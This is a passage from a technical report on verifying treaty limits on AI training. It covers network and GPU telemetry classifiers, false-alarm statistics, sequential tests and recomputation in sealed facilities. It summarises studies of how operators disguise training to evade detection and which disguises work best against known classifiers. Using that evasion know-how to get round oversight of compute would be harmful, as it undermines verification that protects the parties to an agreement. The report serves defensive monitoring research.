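Here xₜ is the traffic in reading t and x̄ is the average over the window. The flow matrix also provides features, such as how many partners each machine has, what share of machine pairs exchange data, and how many of those pairs recur in the next window.

Suppose the readings are one second apart. In the 16-replica training example, one reading in ten contains the whole 19.7-gigabyte gradient exchange and the others contain almost nothing. When a share p of the readings are equal and the rest are zero, the coefficient of variation is √((1 − p)/p), which is 3 for p = 0.1. If the operator overlaps the exchange with the backward pass, traffic fills about 6.7 of every ten seconds and the coefficient drops to 0.7. The autocorrelation still peaks at ten seconds, so periodicity is the more dependable feature here. The earlier examples would give roughly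 these values:

| Feature | Training, 16 replicas | Grid simulation | Decoding for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rate per accelerator | 15.7 Gb/s | 5 Gb/s | About 150 Gb/s |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.7 to 3 | Near 0 | Low, drifting with demand |
| Autocorrelation at ten seconds | High | No distinct peak | No distinct peak |
| Partners each accelerator sends to | Up to 3 | Up to 6 | Up to 143 |

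The verifier then trains the classifier on windows whose labels it knows. A common choice is a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a window's features and votes for one label. The share of trees that vote "training" is the window's score, and the verifier flags windows that score above a threshold.

The verifier needs to test the classifier on data that wasn't used to train it. Windows from the same run are often nearly identical, so if some are in the training data and others in the test data, the classifier can score well by recognising the run instead of the kind of work. Putting all of a run's windows in the same set prevents this, but the test data may still contain new runs of programs that the classifier was trained on. To learn how the classifier handles an unfamiliar program, the verifier has to leave every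 run of that program out of the training data.

Finally, the verifier combines the results from individual windows to classify the job. One rule is to raise an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold. If the classifier wrongly flags 3% of permitted windows and the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm in any five windows is about 0.03%. If it detects 90% of training windows, again with independent errors, the chance of an alarm in any five windows of training is about 99%.

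The errors are unlikely to be independent across windows. A permitted program whose traffic resembles training will probably resemble it in every window, so combining windows won't correct the error. The verifier should therefore count errors by job and by program as well as by window.

### A test on network traffic

Few researchers have trained classifiers on traffic from inside data centers. *Application identification in data centres* (Popeanga, 2025), a University of Cambridge dissertation, found no earlier work devoted to the problem, although TReco had already classified supercomputer programs by their traffic matrices. Popeanga ran three programs from a Meta benchmark suite: an in-memory cache, a web application modelled on Instagram and a service that ranks items for a feed. They ran on a single rack of servers with 10-gigabit links. A switch copied the traffic to separate capture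 machines, and software computed 203 features for each connection.

All three types of classifier tested, including a random forest, identified the programs with 100% accuracy. Popeanga attributes this to how different the programs were. For some features, such as the typical gap between packets, the ranking service's values barely overlapped with the other two programs' values. The web application also supplied about 90% of the connections, so a classifier that always guessed "web application" would have been about 90% accurate.

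Popeanga used 80% of the connections for training and 20% for testing, but does not say whether connections from the same run stayed together. The cache program had only 12 runs with about 600 connections each, so a random split would almost certainly put connections from every run in both the training and test sets. The programs differ so much that the result might have been perfect even without this overlap.

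In a second, harder test, Popeanga ran the ranking service at 5, 8 and 10 queries per second and tried to tell the three levels apart. The random forest achieved 83% accuracy, and the other two feature-based methods achieved 58% and 52%. A neural network reached 95%, but it used the first 800 bytes of each connection, which network telemetry does not include. Without the packet headers, its accuracy was 85%. Headers contain addresses, port numbers and timestamps, so the neural network may have partly learned to recognise particular runs.

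A verifier could get some of the dissertation's most useful features from flow records, including the duration of a connection and the number of bytes sent from client to server, which both distinguished the programs well. Flow records do not contain packet sizes or the gaps between packets, and features specific to TCP, the ordinary internet protocol, would be missing on networks like Meta's, which do not use it for exchanges between accelerators. The features also require a complete connection. The cache and ranking connections stayed open for a whole run, so a verifier watching a month-long job would have to calculate features window by window.

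None of the three programs trained or ran a large AI model. The dissertation shows that the procedure works on network data, but its error rates are weak evidence of how often a classifier would mistake a climate model for AI training.

### Classifying work from chip sensors

Much more evidence comes from the accelerators themselves. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. They read nine counters once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received over PCIe, which connects the GPU to the rest of the server.

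The runs comprised 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work. The last group included 65 scientific runs, such as Fourier transforms and simulations of moving bodies, which most AI classification tests lack. Rahman and Tajdari calculated 166 features per window, mostly simple statistics for each counter, and kept all the windows from a run on the same side of the split. A random forest with 400 trees gave these results for 30-second windows:

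| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% |
| Detection rate | 98.9% |
| False-positive rate | 3.06% |
| Positive predictive value | 97.4% |

The positive predictive value is high partly because well over half the runs were training. Shortening the windows to five seconds hardly changed the accuracy.

Rahman and Tajdari present the 98.2% as a baseline for undisguised work, but it rests on 1,396 runs, and they made only 983 undisguised runs. At least 413 of the 1,396 must therefore be disguised training. The 98.2% is also hard to reconcile with their claim that a classifier trained on data from all nine GPU models is 100% accurate on new, undisguised work. The disguised runs can't fully explain the difference, because the 3.06% false-positive rate concerns permitted work, none of which was disguised. Perhaps the 100% refers to whole runs and the 98.2% to windows, since a run can be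 labeled correctly even when a few of its windows are not.

Leaving each undisguised program out of the training data in turn gives a better estimate of accuracy on an unfamiliar program. In that test, accuracy on the omitted program averaged 97.6%.

None of Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so their results are not evidence about how well traffic between accelerators reveals training. The paper lists NVLink measurements among the signals that a fuller monitoring system could add. Rahman and Tajdari write that their classifier learned to recognise the all-gather and reduce-scatter traffic of fully sharded training on NVLink, inside the server, but it may have picked up indirect effects, such as dips in power or processor use while a GPU waited for data.

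The 98.2% comes from 26,496 windows, but these cover fewer than 60 permitted programs, so the sample is also smaller than it looks. If the classifier flagged two of these programs every time, they could by themselves produce a false-positive rate of about 3%. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test inference services with many simultaneous users, which would be among the most common permitted jobs in a real data center.

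### Detecting disguised training

An operator who wants to hide training may disguise the job by changing how it runs. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise in five rounds and retrained the classifier after each round. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested four disguises using a probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200 GPU. Their classifier, also a random forest, had been 97% accurate on 930 ordinary recordings when tested on AI models that were not in its training data.

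| Test | Disguised training detected |
|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, disguise in the training data | 100% |
| Rahman and Tajdari, disguise left out, classifier unknown to the evader | 59–100%, average 95% |
| Rahman and Tajdari, disguise left out, classifier known to the evader | 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, three of the four disguises, each left out in turn | At least 99% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, the fourth disguise, left out | 48–88% |

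Adding a test for the moment when the weights change raised the last figure to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp also found that the disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected an average of 92.2% of disguised training across all 20 families when they trained it without examples from the family being tested. (Gargiulo and Kulp cite 98.2% for this, but that is the accuracy on the pooled data.) A determined evader would look for the disguise that works best, so the worst-case 43% is more relevant than the average. Retraining on examples of the disguise restored detection to 100% each time, but a treaty verifier might never get such examples.

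Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use ultimately favours the defender, because training takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same number of tokens. But a verifier doesn't know how many tokens a job has processed, and a GPU running inference at full load can draw about as much power as one that is training. Their own measurements also show overlap, with 35% of the 286 non-training configurations falling within training's range for arithmetic per byte of memory traffic. They conclude that a classifier has to look at patterns over time.

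Training on several GPUs was easier to detect, at 99.6% or more for every family left out. This is encouraging for network monitoring, which only concerns jobs that use many accelerators. But each of these jobs ran within a single server of up to eight GPUs, where ordinary network switches would have recorded nothing.

### One-class checks

A one-class check needs no examples of disguised training. Kimpson (2026) tested such a check in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using one H200 and a small, 168-million-parameter model. A probe on the supply cable recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. The declared work was prefill, decoding and idling.

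The check uses an isolation forest, which splits the recorded windows at random again and again. A window that differs from the rest soon ends up alone, so a small number of splits gives it a high score. Kimpson fitted the forest to recordings of declared work, then used separate recordings of the same kind of work to set the threshold. If S is the set of scores in those separate recordings, the threshold is:

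τ = the value that 5% of the scores in S exceed

The check flagged at least 99.9% of windows in every group of disguised training, though it had not been trained on any of these groups. On the test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decoding windows and 0.1% of idle windows. Kimpson measured most of the detection rates on development data, but also ran the check continuously through the test day with a three-of-five alarm rule. In that run, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds.

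The continuous check raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm came, and decoding for the other 0.475. The lack of alarms during decoding is weak evidence because the period was so short. By the usual rule, if no events occur in T hours, the true rate is below 3/T with 95% confidence, which for decoding is 6.3 alarms per hour. The test day contained no prefill.

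An alarm from a one-class check means only that the work differs from the declaration. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and the scores were about the same as for training. Such alarms are correct if the agreement requires the operator to declare all work. If the agreement forbids only large training runs, the verifier needs further evidence to identify the undeclared work.

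### A clean reference recording

The weak point of this method is the reference, the recordings of declared work. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, in which the check raises alarms on permitted work, from silent ones, in which it misses training and gives no sign of a problem.

Leaving a declared workload out of the reference entirely would be a nuisance, but the verifier would notice the mistake at once. With a reference that contained only decoding, the alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time.

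A mismatch between the two parts of the reference is more dangerous. When Kimpson fitted the forest to decoding alone but set the threshold with both decoding and idle recordings, the idle windows scored high because the forest had not been fitted to any. This raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786, above the scores for training. The check then missed all 188 episodes, but it appeared to be working perfectly because it raised no alarms on declared work.

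The classifier can also fail silently if the reference recordings contain training. Only 5% of scores exceed the threshold, so if about 5% of the recordings used to set it contain training, the threshold can rise to the level of training scores. If the recordings used to fit the forest contain training, similar training will look normal. The verifier therefore has to witness the reference recordings being made and make sure that nothing else is running.

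The verifier should also run known training periodically to check that the alarm works. This test would have exposed the mismatched reference, which caused the check to flag only 0.17% of openly run training. It would not expose every failure, because a check with a slightly raised threshold can still catch obvious training but miss training that looks more like the declared work. Kimpson recommends including test cases that resemble the declared work as closely as the cheating the verifier hopes to detect.

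A reference also has to cover more than one day. In a separate trial, each reference was a short sample from a single decoding run, and the check wrongly flagged 11% of the rest of that run but 29% of decoding from other days.

### Timed puzzles and performance counters

All these methods need measurements that the operator can't falsify. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for cases where neither the server nor the GPU can be trusted, which is to send the GPU small computing tasks and time the answers. A task might be a large matrix multiplication with random inputs, so that the operator can't prepare the answer in advance. If the GPU is busy with something else, correct answers should arrive late. Monfared and colleagues regard the timings as rough indicators of use, not proof. A busy GPU could be running training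 or inference, so the method seems better suited to checking whether a supposedly idle machine is idle.

Detailed performance counters can show more about the type of work. Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Wave*, use them to check which model an inference service is running. Rahman and Tajdari report that this method identified inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy but added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. A one-hour job would therefore take 13 to 54 hours, which rules out continuous monitoring. The method distinguishes one kind of inference from another, so these accuracy figures don't measure how well it can tell inference from training. Switches can record network flows without slowing the job, which gives network telemetry a practical advantage.

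### What should carry over to network data

Kimpson's findings about the reference should apply to network data, because they follow from how the check sets its threshold. A network reference would need to include checkpoints, model loading and restarts as well as normal operation. If a climate model writes its results every hour and the reference omits those writes, the check might raise an alarm every hour. If the recordings used to set the threshold included the writes but the reference did not, the threshold could rise enough for the check to miss training.

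Network classifiers will probably also perform poorly on unfamiliar workloads, as GPU classifiers have. Kimpson tested two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published for the same model of GPU. The one trained with disguised examples labelled every window of declared prefill as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of prefill windows but missed one of the hidden training runs entirely. Networks vary more from site to site than two GPUs of the same model do, so a verifier should expect at least as much trouble when using a network classifier in a new data center.

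The error rates should not carry over to network telemetry. None of the chip tests used more than one server, so there was no traffic between servers to measure. Chip sensors also respond to activity that has no direct counterpart in flow records. Gargiulo and Kulp found that training stood out most clearly in the brief phase when each GPU updates its weights, which mainly involves local memory. The closest equivalent on the network is the gradient exchange, which is rare in low-communication training.

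Five-second windows are also too short for large training runs. Kimpson calculated detection rates using only windows that contained a complete update of the weights, and no five-second window could contain a complete ten-second training step. A network classifier would probably need windows of at least a minute to cover several steps, with readings no more than a few seconds apart. *SAKURAONE* (2026), which describes a cluster for developing language models, reports that 60-second readings smoothed out the short bursts of training traffic.

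The same cluster shows why the verifier has to group machines before it calculates features. The switch counters covered all the traffic in a pod, so a six-node job running at the same time inflated another job's figures. A classifier given such totals would have to label a mixture of jobs. The chip tests avoided this problem because each recording came from a known GPU or server.

It is unknown how well a network classifier would detect disguised training. A disguise that changes a GPU's power draw may not change the traffic between replicas, in which case combining power and network measurements would help. Another disguise might change both. A fair test should include disguises that the classifier's designers have not seen and report the worst result as well as the average.

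Such a test would also have to be much larger than previous tests. The formula that bounds Kimpson's alarm rate also applies to counts of jobs. If a classifier makes no errors on n independent jobs, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1% of permitted jobs cause false alarms would therefore take about 300 permitted jobs without an error, from many different programs. Showing that the classifier catches at least 90% of large training runs would take about 30 such runs without a miss. Recording 30 real runs would require the cooperation of several AI companies. Researchers could start with programs such as DLNetBench, which imitate the communication of training, and use a few real runs to check that they imitate it closely enough.

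## Choosing the alarm level when violations are rare

Even a false-positive rate well below 1% can produce more false alarms than real ones, because a data center may run thousands of permitted jobs for every violation. Stefan Axelsson described this problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and developed it in a journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He was writing about software that watches computers for signs of an attack, and he concluded that false alarms, not missed attacks, are the main limit on its usefulness.

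### Bayes' rule

Suppose a share π of all jobs are violations, and the classifier has detection rate D and false-positive rate F. Flagged violations then make up a share πD of all jobs, and wrongly flagged permitted jobs make up (1 − π)F. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

PPV = πD ÷ (πD + (1 − π)F)

If false alarms greatly outnumber real ones, the PPV is close to πD/F. Halving the false-positive rate then nearly doubles the PPV, while raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% increases it by only a tenth.

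Axelsson imagined a small office network that logs a million records a day and suffers two attacks a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Attacks account for 2 in 100,000 records. If a detector catches every attack and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. He cited research on industrial control rooms to argue that most people would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

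Now take a data center that runs 10,000 jobs a month, one of them a violation. Suppose its classifier has the 98.9% detection rate and 3.06% false-positive rate from the chip tests by Rahman and Tajdari. It wrongly flags 9,999 × 0.0306 ≈ 306 permitted jobs, so:

PPV = 0.989 ÷ (0.989 + 306) ≈ 0.32%

The verifier would have to investigate about 310 alarms to find one violation. To get only one false alarm a month, it would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 9,999, or about 0.01%, and even then only half the alarms would be real violations. By the 3/n rule, showing that a classifier achieves this rate would take about 30,000 permitted jobs without a false alarm, or three months of the data center's work.

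This example illustrates the scale of the problem and is not a prediction for a real network classifier. Rahman and Tajdari measured their rates on 30-second windows of data from chips, whereas the example applies them to whole jobs. The assumed rate of one violation a month is also probably high. If ten such data centers had one violation between them in a year, the same classifier would raise about 37,000 false alarms for that one violation.

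The verifier can improve these odds by first excluding jobs that are too small to break the rule. If only 200 of the 10,000 jobs are large enough, the same error rates give about six false alarms a month, and one alarm in seven is real. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because large permitted jobs probably resemble violations more than small ones do. The verifier must also link the parts of a divided run before applying the size limit.

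### Repeated testing

A monitor that classifies every window makes far more decisions than one per job. There are about 1.05 million 30-second windows in a year, so at a 3.06% false-positive rate, a single accelerator doing only permitted work would produce about 32,000 false flags. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n windows is:

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

This passes 50% after 23 windows, or less than 12 minutes.

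Kimpson's one-class check has a false-alarm rate of one per 8.8 hours. At that rate, each monitored unit would raise about 1,000 false alarms a year, and 1,000 units would raise about a million.

A rate based on one event is very uncertain, however. When one random event is observed, the usual 95% interval for the expected number is 0.025 to 5.6, or 25 to 5,500 alarms a year. Kimpson's upper bound for decoding alone, 6.3 alarms an hour, would allow 55,000 a year. The test therefore can't show whether false alarms would be a minor nuisance or make the system unusable.

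### Accumulating evidence

Requiring persistence, as the three-of-five rule does, removes isolated errors but ignores any evidence from more than five windows ago. A sequential test keeps a running measure of the evidence and raises an alarm once it is strong enough. The classic version comes from Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. For each window, the verifier divides the probability of the result x if the job is a violation by its probability if the job is permitted. It then multiplies these ratios together:

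Λₙ = [P(x₁ | violation) ÷ P(x₁ | permitted)] × … × [P(xₙ | violation) ÷ P(xₙ | permitted)]

The verifier raises an alarm when Λ reaches a chosen level A. If the windows are independent, the chance that Λ ever reaches A for a permitted job is at most 1/A, however long the verifier watches. Setting A to 10,000 then limits false alarms to at most about one per 10,000 jobs.

With the borrowed error rates, a flagged window multiplies Λ by 0.989/0.0306, or about 32. An unflagged window multiplies it by 0.011/0.9694, or about 0.011. A job might then produce this sequence:

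| Window | Result | Λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flagged | 32 |
| 2 | Flagged | 1,045 |
| 3 | Not flagged | 12 |
| 4 | Flagged | 383 |
| 5 | Flagged | 12,400 |

The alarm comes after the fifth window, or two and a half minutes. Three flagged windows in a row would have triggered it. Even if a disguise cut the detection rate to 43%, the test would need about a dozen windows on average, provided the verifier calculated its ratios for that disguise.

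A month-long job needs a modified test, because the operator could run inference first and switch to training later. After an hour of permitted work, Λ would be so low that it would take more than an hour of training to bring it back up. A cumulative-sum test avoids this by adding the logarithms of the ratios and never letting the total fall below zero:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln[P(xₙ | violation) ÷ P(xₙ | permitted)])

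Earlier permitted work can no longer cancel out later training. The drawback is that every job will eventually cause a false alarm, so the verifier chooses the average interval between false alarms. If the windows are independent and the alarm level is ln A, the interval averages at least A windows. For a one-year interval, A must be about 1.05 million, and four flagged windows in a row would be just enough to raise an alarm.

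Network security researchers have used both kinds of test. The method in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) needed only four or five connection attempts to recognise a computer probing a network for weaknesses. Rohloff and Basar used cumulative sums to detect outbreaks of computer worms. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Jung, Schechter and Berger, 2004) points out that fixed limits on failed connections over a set period can miss slow scanning. A fixed limit on traffic between groups could miss low-communication training for the same reason.

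These tests require the verifier to know how likely each result is during a violation, which is hard to estimate for an unfamiliar disguise. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used a test that needs only examples of permitted work. They simulated a data center's power draw and gave each five-minute window a score for how strongly it showed a regular training cycle. They then compared the score with those of 5,000 permitted windows:

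p = (1 + number of permitted windows scoring at least as high) ÷ 5,001

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

For permitted work, e averages about 1, so the product of successive e values is unlikely to become large. The test raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over a whole run below about 0.1% if the windows are independent. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 permitted ones has an e of about 35, so two in a row trigger the alarm. If each window has a p of 1%, e is 5 and the alarm takes five windows.

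The sequential test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of permitted work. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who hid training by varying the amount of work in each step. One disguise hid 55% of individual windows, but the test caught 68% of the runs using it within an hour and all of them within six hours. A stronger disguise hid 73% of windows, and 13% of runs went undetected for a whole day. For nearly all of those, the evidence did not grow on average, so watching longer would not have helped. In small-scale training, the stronger disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result. Accumulating evidence can help considerably when single windows are unreliable, but these detection rates apply to modelled power data, not to network traffic.

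### Correlated windows and shared causes

The gains from accumulation depend on each window providing new evidence, and often it doesn't. Rahman and Tajdari started a new 30-second window every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows shared half their data. Kimpson's monitor started a new five-second window every second, so five consecutive windows covered only nine seconds.

If the errors in any two of n windows have correlation ρ, a standard approximation for how many independent windows they are worth is:

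effective number of windows = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1 between windows, the 120 windows in an hour provide about as much information as nine independent ones, and a month of windows provides no more than ten would.

Using windows that don't overlap removes one source of correlation, but errors can also share a cause. For example, one classifier Kimpson tested labeled all prefill as training. A sequential test using such a classifier would soon raise a false alarm on prefill, and the apparent evidence of training would grow with each additional window.

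In the 10,000-job example, suppose a tenth of the falsely flagged windows come from jobs that the classifier always flags. These jobs are about 0.3% of the total, so they cause about 31 false alarms a month, and waiting longer before raising an alarm does not remove them. Many errors can also occur at once, for instance when an update to a communication library changes the traffic of hundreds of jobs on the same day.

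The verifier should therefore set the alarm level using whole permitted jobs, not individual windows. Kimpson and colleagues note that false alarms at a real facility might be correlated over weeks, and recommend calibrating on that facility's own data. Finding the cause of each false alarm also helps. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that false positives should be analyzed as deeply as true positives. If the 31 alarms come from two programs, the verifier can add both to the classifier's training data. Exempting them instead would be risky, because a prover could disguise training as one of them.

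### Combining signals

A second kind of measurement, such as power, can provide evidence that more network windows cannot. If a network classifier and a power classifier both had the borrowed error rates and their errors were independent, requiring both to flag a job would reduce the false-positive rate to 0.0306², or 0.094%. The data center would then have about nine false alarms a month instead of 306, and the detection rate would fall slightly, to 97.8%.

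The errors are probably not independent. A climate model with a regular time step might look like training in both its traffic and its power draw. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their power test detects a regular schedule, not training itself, and that dedicated prefill servers or offline batch inference could trigger it. A signal such as the size and timing of checkpoints might be a better second test because its errors would have different causes.

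Requiring both signals also lets a prover escape detection by disguising only one of them. Raising an alarm when either signal is suspicious prevents this but nearly doubles the false alarms, to about 600 a month. When Gargiulo and Kulp added a test for weight updates to their power classifier, they limited the extra false alarms by setting the test's threshold so that it relabelled no permitted recording as training. But they had fewer than 930 permitted recordings, so their result is still consistent with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, which would add about 30 false alarms a month in the example.

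### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

The best alarm level depends on how much worse it is to miss a violation than to raise a false alarm. If C_miss and C_false are the costs of the two errors, then:

expected cost per job = π(1 − D) × C_miss + (1 − π)F × C_false

Raising the alarm level lowers both D and F, so there are fewer false alarms but more misses. The verifier should choose the level that minimizes the total harm from both. It can often do this without retraining the classifier. For example, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier outputs the probability that a workload is training, and they expect a regulator to set a lower alarm level than a cloud company that wants to avoid flagging its customers.

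The table applies the formula to the 10,000-job example, giving each false alarm a weight of 1. The low alarm level uses the borrowed error rates, while the medium and high levels use invented ones.

| Alarm level | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Monthly cost if a miss costs 10 | If a miss costs 1,000 | If a miss costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98.9% | 3.06% | 306 | 317 | 416 |
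| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | 11 | 110 | 1,010 |
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 5 | 401 | 4,001 |
| No alarms | 0% | 0% | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The high level is best when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and the low level is best when a miss is 10,000 times as bad. A classifier with a low PPV can therefore still be useful. Investigating all 306 false alarms is better than having no monitoring if a miss is more than about 309 times as bad as a false alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly argues that acting on every security signal is expensive but ignoring them all defeats the purpose of the system, and it proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise.

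The formula is hard to use because two of its inputs depend partly on the verifier. The burden of a false alarm depends on how the verifier responds, and automatically requesting more detailed telemetry is much less burdensome than sending inspectors. The share of violations depends partly on the monitoring, since a state may decide not to cheat if it expects to be caught. A verifier who lowered the detection rate because violations seemed rare could make them more common. The verifier should therefore test its chosen alarm level against a range of violation rates, including higher ones than it has observed.

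### How long the verifier can wait

Unlike an attack on a computer network, a large training run usually leaves time to gather more evidence. In the earlier example, 1,000 accelerators took 29 days to reach the draft treaty's limit. The power test needed six hours to catch every run using the weaker disguise, which is less than 1% of that time. A delay as short as Kimpson's three-second median would therefore have little benefit here. Deciding once a day instead of after every 30-second window would also reduce the decisions per job from 2,880 a day to one, and a full day's traffic would be more likely to include rare events such as DiLoCo synchronisations.

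The waiting time should be shorter for larger jobs. If the verifier wants to decide before a run has used a tenth of its allowance, it has about 69 hours for a run on 1,000 accelerators but 42 minutes for one on 100,000. Few permitted jobs are likely to use 100,000 accelerators, so the verifier could set a lower alarm level for jobs of that size without causing many false alarms.

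## Following up an alarm under a treaty, and what a false one costs

After an alarm, the verifier has to find out what the job was before a possible violator can finish it, while learning as little as possible about anything else. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous evidence in order of severity. The verifier can ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious area more closely, use methods that would normally be too intrusive, or demand that the prover switch off some or all of its accelerators during the investigation. For network telemetry, this suggests a procedure like the following:

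| Step | What the verifier does | What it exposes | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck the data | Looks for missing records, wrongly grouped machines and known causes of false alarms | Nothing new | Minutes to hours |
| Compare with declarations | Looks for a declared job with the same machines, size and timing | Nothing new if the verifier already holds the declarations | Hours |
| Ask for an explanation | Asks the prover what the job was | The job's purpose, and which job the classifier flagged | 2 to 4 days |
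| Seek a second kind of evidence | Examines power readings or checkpoint traffic, or interviews staff | How heavily the prover uses its chips, and for what | Days |
| Inspect or recompute | Visits the site, or has a sample of the work repeated | The site's layout, or code and data inside a sealed facility | Days to weeks |
| Refer the case | Presents the evidence to the other parties | The accusation itself | Days to months |

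Only the time for an explanation follows a precedent. The others are estimates, because nobody has run such a procedure for AI.

Rechecking the data and comparing it with declarations should clear many false alarms with little effort. For example, 16 permitted jobs may have looked like one because they used the same storage server, or the flagged job may be an approved run in the draft treaty's middle band.

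A request for an explanation reveals to the prover which job looked suspicious. An operator who was hiding a run could then stop it, delete its checkpoints and design a better disguise. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring operators to keep all logs and checkpoints for a fixed period, whether or not there has been an alarm.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, a state must answer a direct request for clarification within 48 hours (CTBTO, 2023). If the request goes through the treaty's Executive Council, the state still has 48 hours to answer, but the Council has 24 hours to forward the request and another 24 to pass on the reply, so one round can take 96 hours.

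This is fast for diplomacy, but a large cluster could exceed the draft treaty's limit within 96 hours. By the earlier estimate, a run needs about 694,000 accelerator-hours to reach that limit. In 96 hours, 1,000 accelerators would use 14% of those hours, while 10,000 would exceed the limit by more than a third. For the largest jobs, the verifier might have to request a pause before it has an explanation.

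Baker and colleagues suggest responding to an unconvincing explanation by concentrating ordinary checks on the suspicious site, such as sampling more of its chips or interviewing more of its staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, does something similar when it remeasures a plant's whole inventory.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes what inspectors could check at a data center, including chip models, security measures and records of large training runs. Inspectors could also trace cables and confirm that a machine declared as storage contains no accelerators. This would settle many disputes about which machines belong to a job, but it would reveal less about what the job computed. An accelerator may hold no trace of last week's work, unlike an underground nuclear explosion,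 which leaves physical traces for inspectors to find.

Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the Council's 51 members, and the Council must decide within 96 hours of the request. A state can base its request on data from the monitoring network, on its own technical intelligence or on both. Voting protects states from inspections based on weak evidence, but a state's allies could block a justified one. The treaty has never entered into force, so the Council has never held such a vote. A treaty between two AI powers would have no neutral members to decide a disputed case.

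### Settling a case by recomputation

Flow records cannot show what a job computed, because they contain none of its data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to preserve that evidence without giving it to the verifier. Their method uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. A hash does not reveal the data, but changing the data changes the hash. In a working draft, Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how the two sides would use the recordings:

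1. Devices on the network links calculate hashes of the traffic as it passes. The verifier keeps the hashes, and the prover keeps the data. The prover also receives a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so it can confirm that nothing but hashes leaves the site.
2. The verifier chooses a random sample of hashes, which after an alarm could come from the disputed period.
3. The prover puts the matching data into a sealed facility, along with the model and settings needed to repeat the work.
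4. Separate computers, each trusted by a different party, check the data against the hashes and repeat the computation.
5. If the computers agree, the facility releases a minimal verdict to both sides.

The prover fails the check outright if the data is missing or does not match its hash. If the data matches but the repeated computation gives a different output, the prover may have lied about the job, supplied the wrong settings or had a technical fault. If the computers' results differ from one another, the facility releases no verdict and the parties investigate the equipment.

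Suppose the verifier has flagged 2,048 accelerators, and the prover says they were summarising stored documents. The sealed facility runs the declared model on a sample of the recorded documents and compares the summaries with the recorded ones. A match shows that the flagged accelerators, or some other machines, did the declared work, but the flagged accelerators may have done other work too. The verifier must therefore also estimate the arithmetic needed for all the summaries and compare it with what the accelerators could have done in that time. Cankaya suggests that repeating the work would make this estimate more accurate, because it can reveal the batch size and how the operator divided the model.

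The sample can be fairly small. By the earlier formula for repeated testing, 300 random checks give the verifier a 95% chance of catching a prover who falsified 1% of the items, if each check always recognises a false item. If the prover falsified 10%, 29 checks would be enough. The number of checks does not depend on the size of the job, so recomputation can take far less computing than the original work.

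A dispute over training is harder to settle this way. The facility could start from a saved checkpoint, repeat a few training steps on the declared examples and compare the result with the next checkpoint. But the devices that Cankaya and colleagues describe record traffic between the data center and the outside world, so they would miss gradient exchanges inside it. Recording all of those exchanges would be expensive. The 16-replica training example moves about 350 petabytes a day. At the storage price that Baker and colleagues use, keeping one day's traffic for a month would cost about $1.3 million, or 13 times the cost of renting the accelerators for that day. So the verifier would have to sample the traffic, or the prover would have to be able to regenerate it on demand.

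Storing users' prompts and answers costs much less. Baker and colleagues estimate that it adds around 0.01% to the cost of inference, though they used older prices and a 70-billion-parameter model. The greater difficulty is that this data may contain medical records or state secrets, which the prover would have to keep for longer than it otherwise might.

Recomputation also needs repeatable results. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. An honest prover could fail the check because of this rounding, and the attempt to resolve one false alarm would create another. To prevent this, the prover must record the exact weights, the chip model, the software versions, how it divided the model and the size of each batch. Cankaya argues that only the batch size changes during inference, which would make the records manageable.

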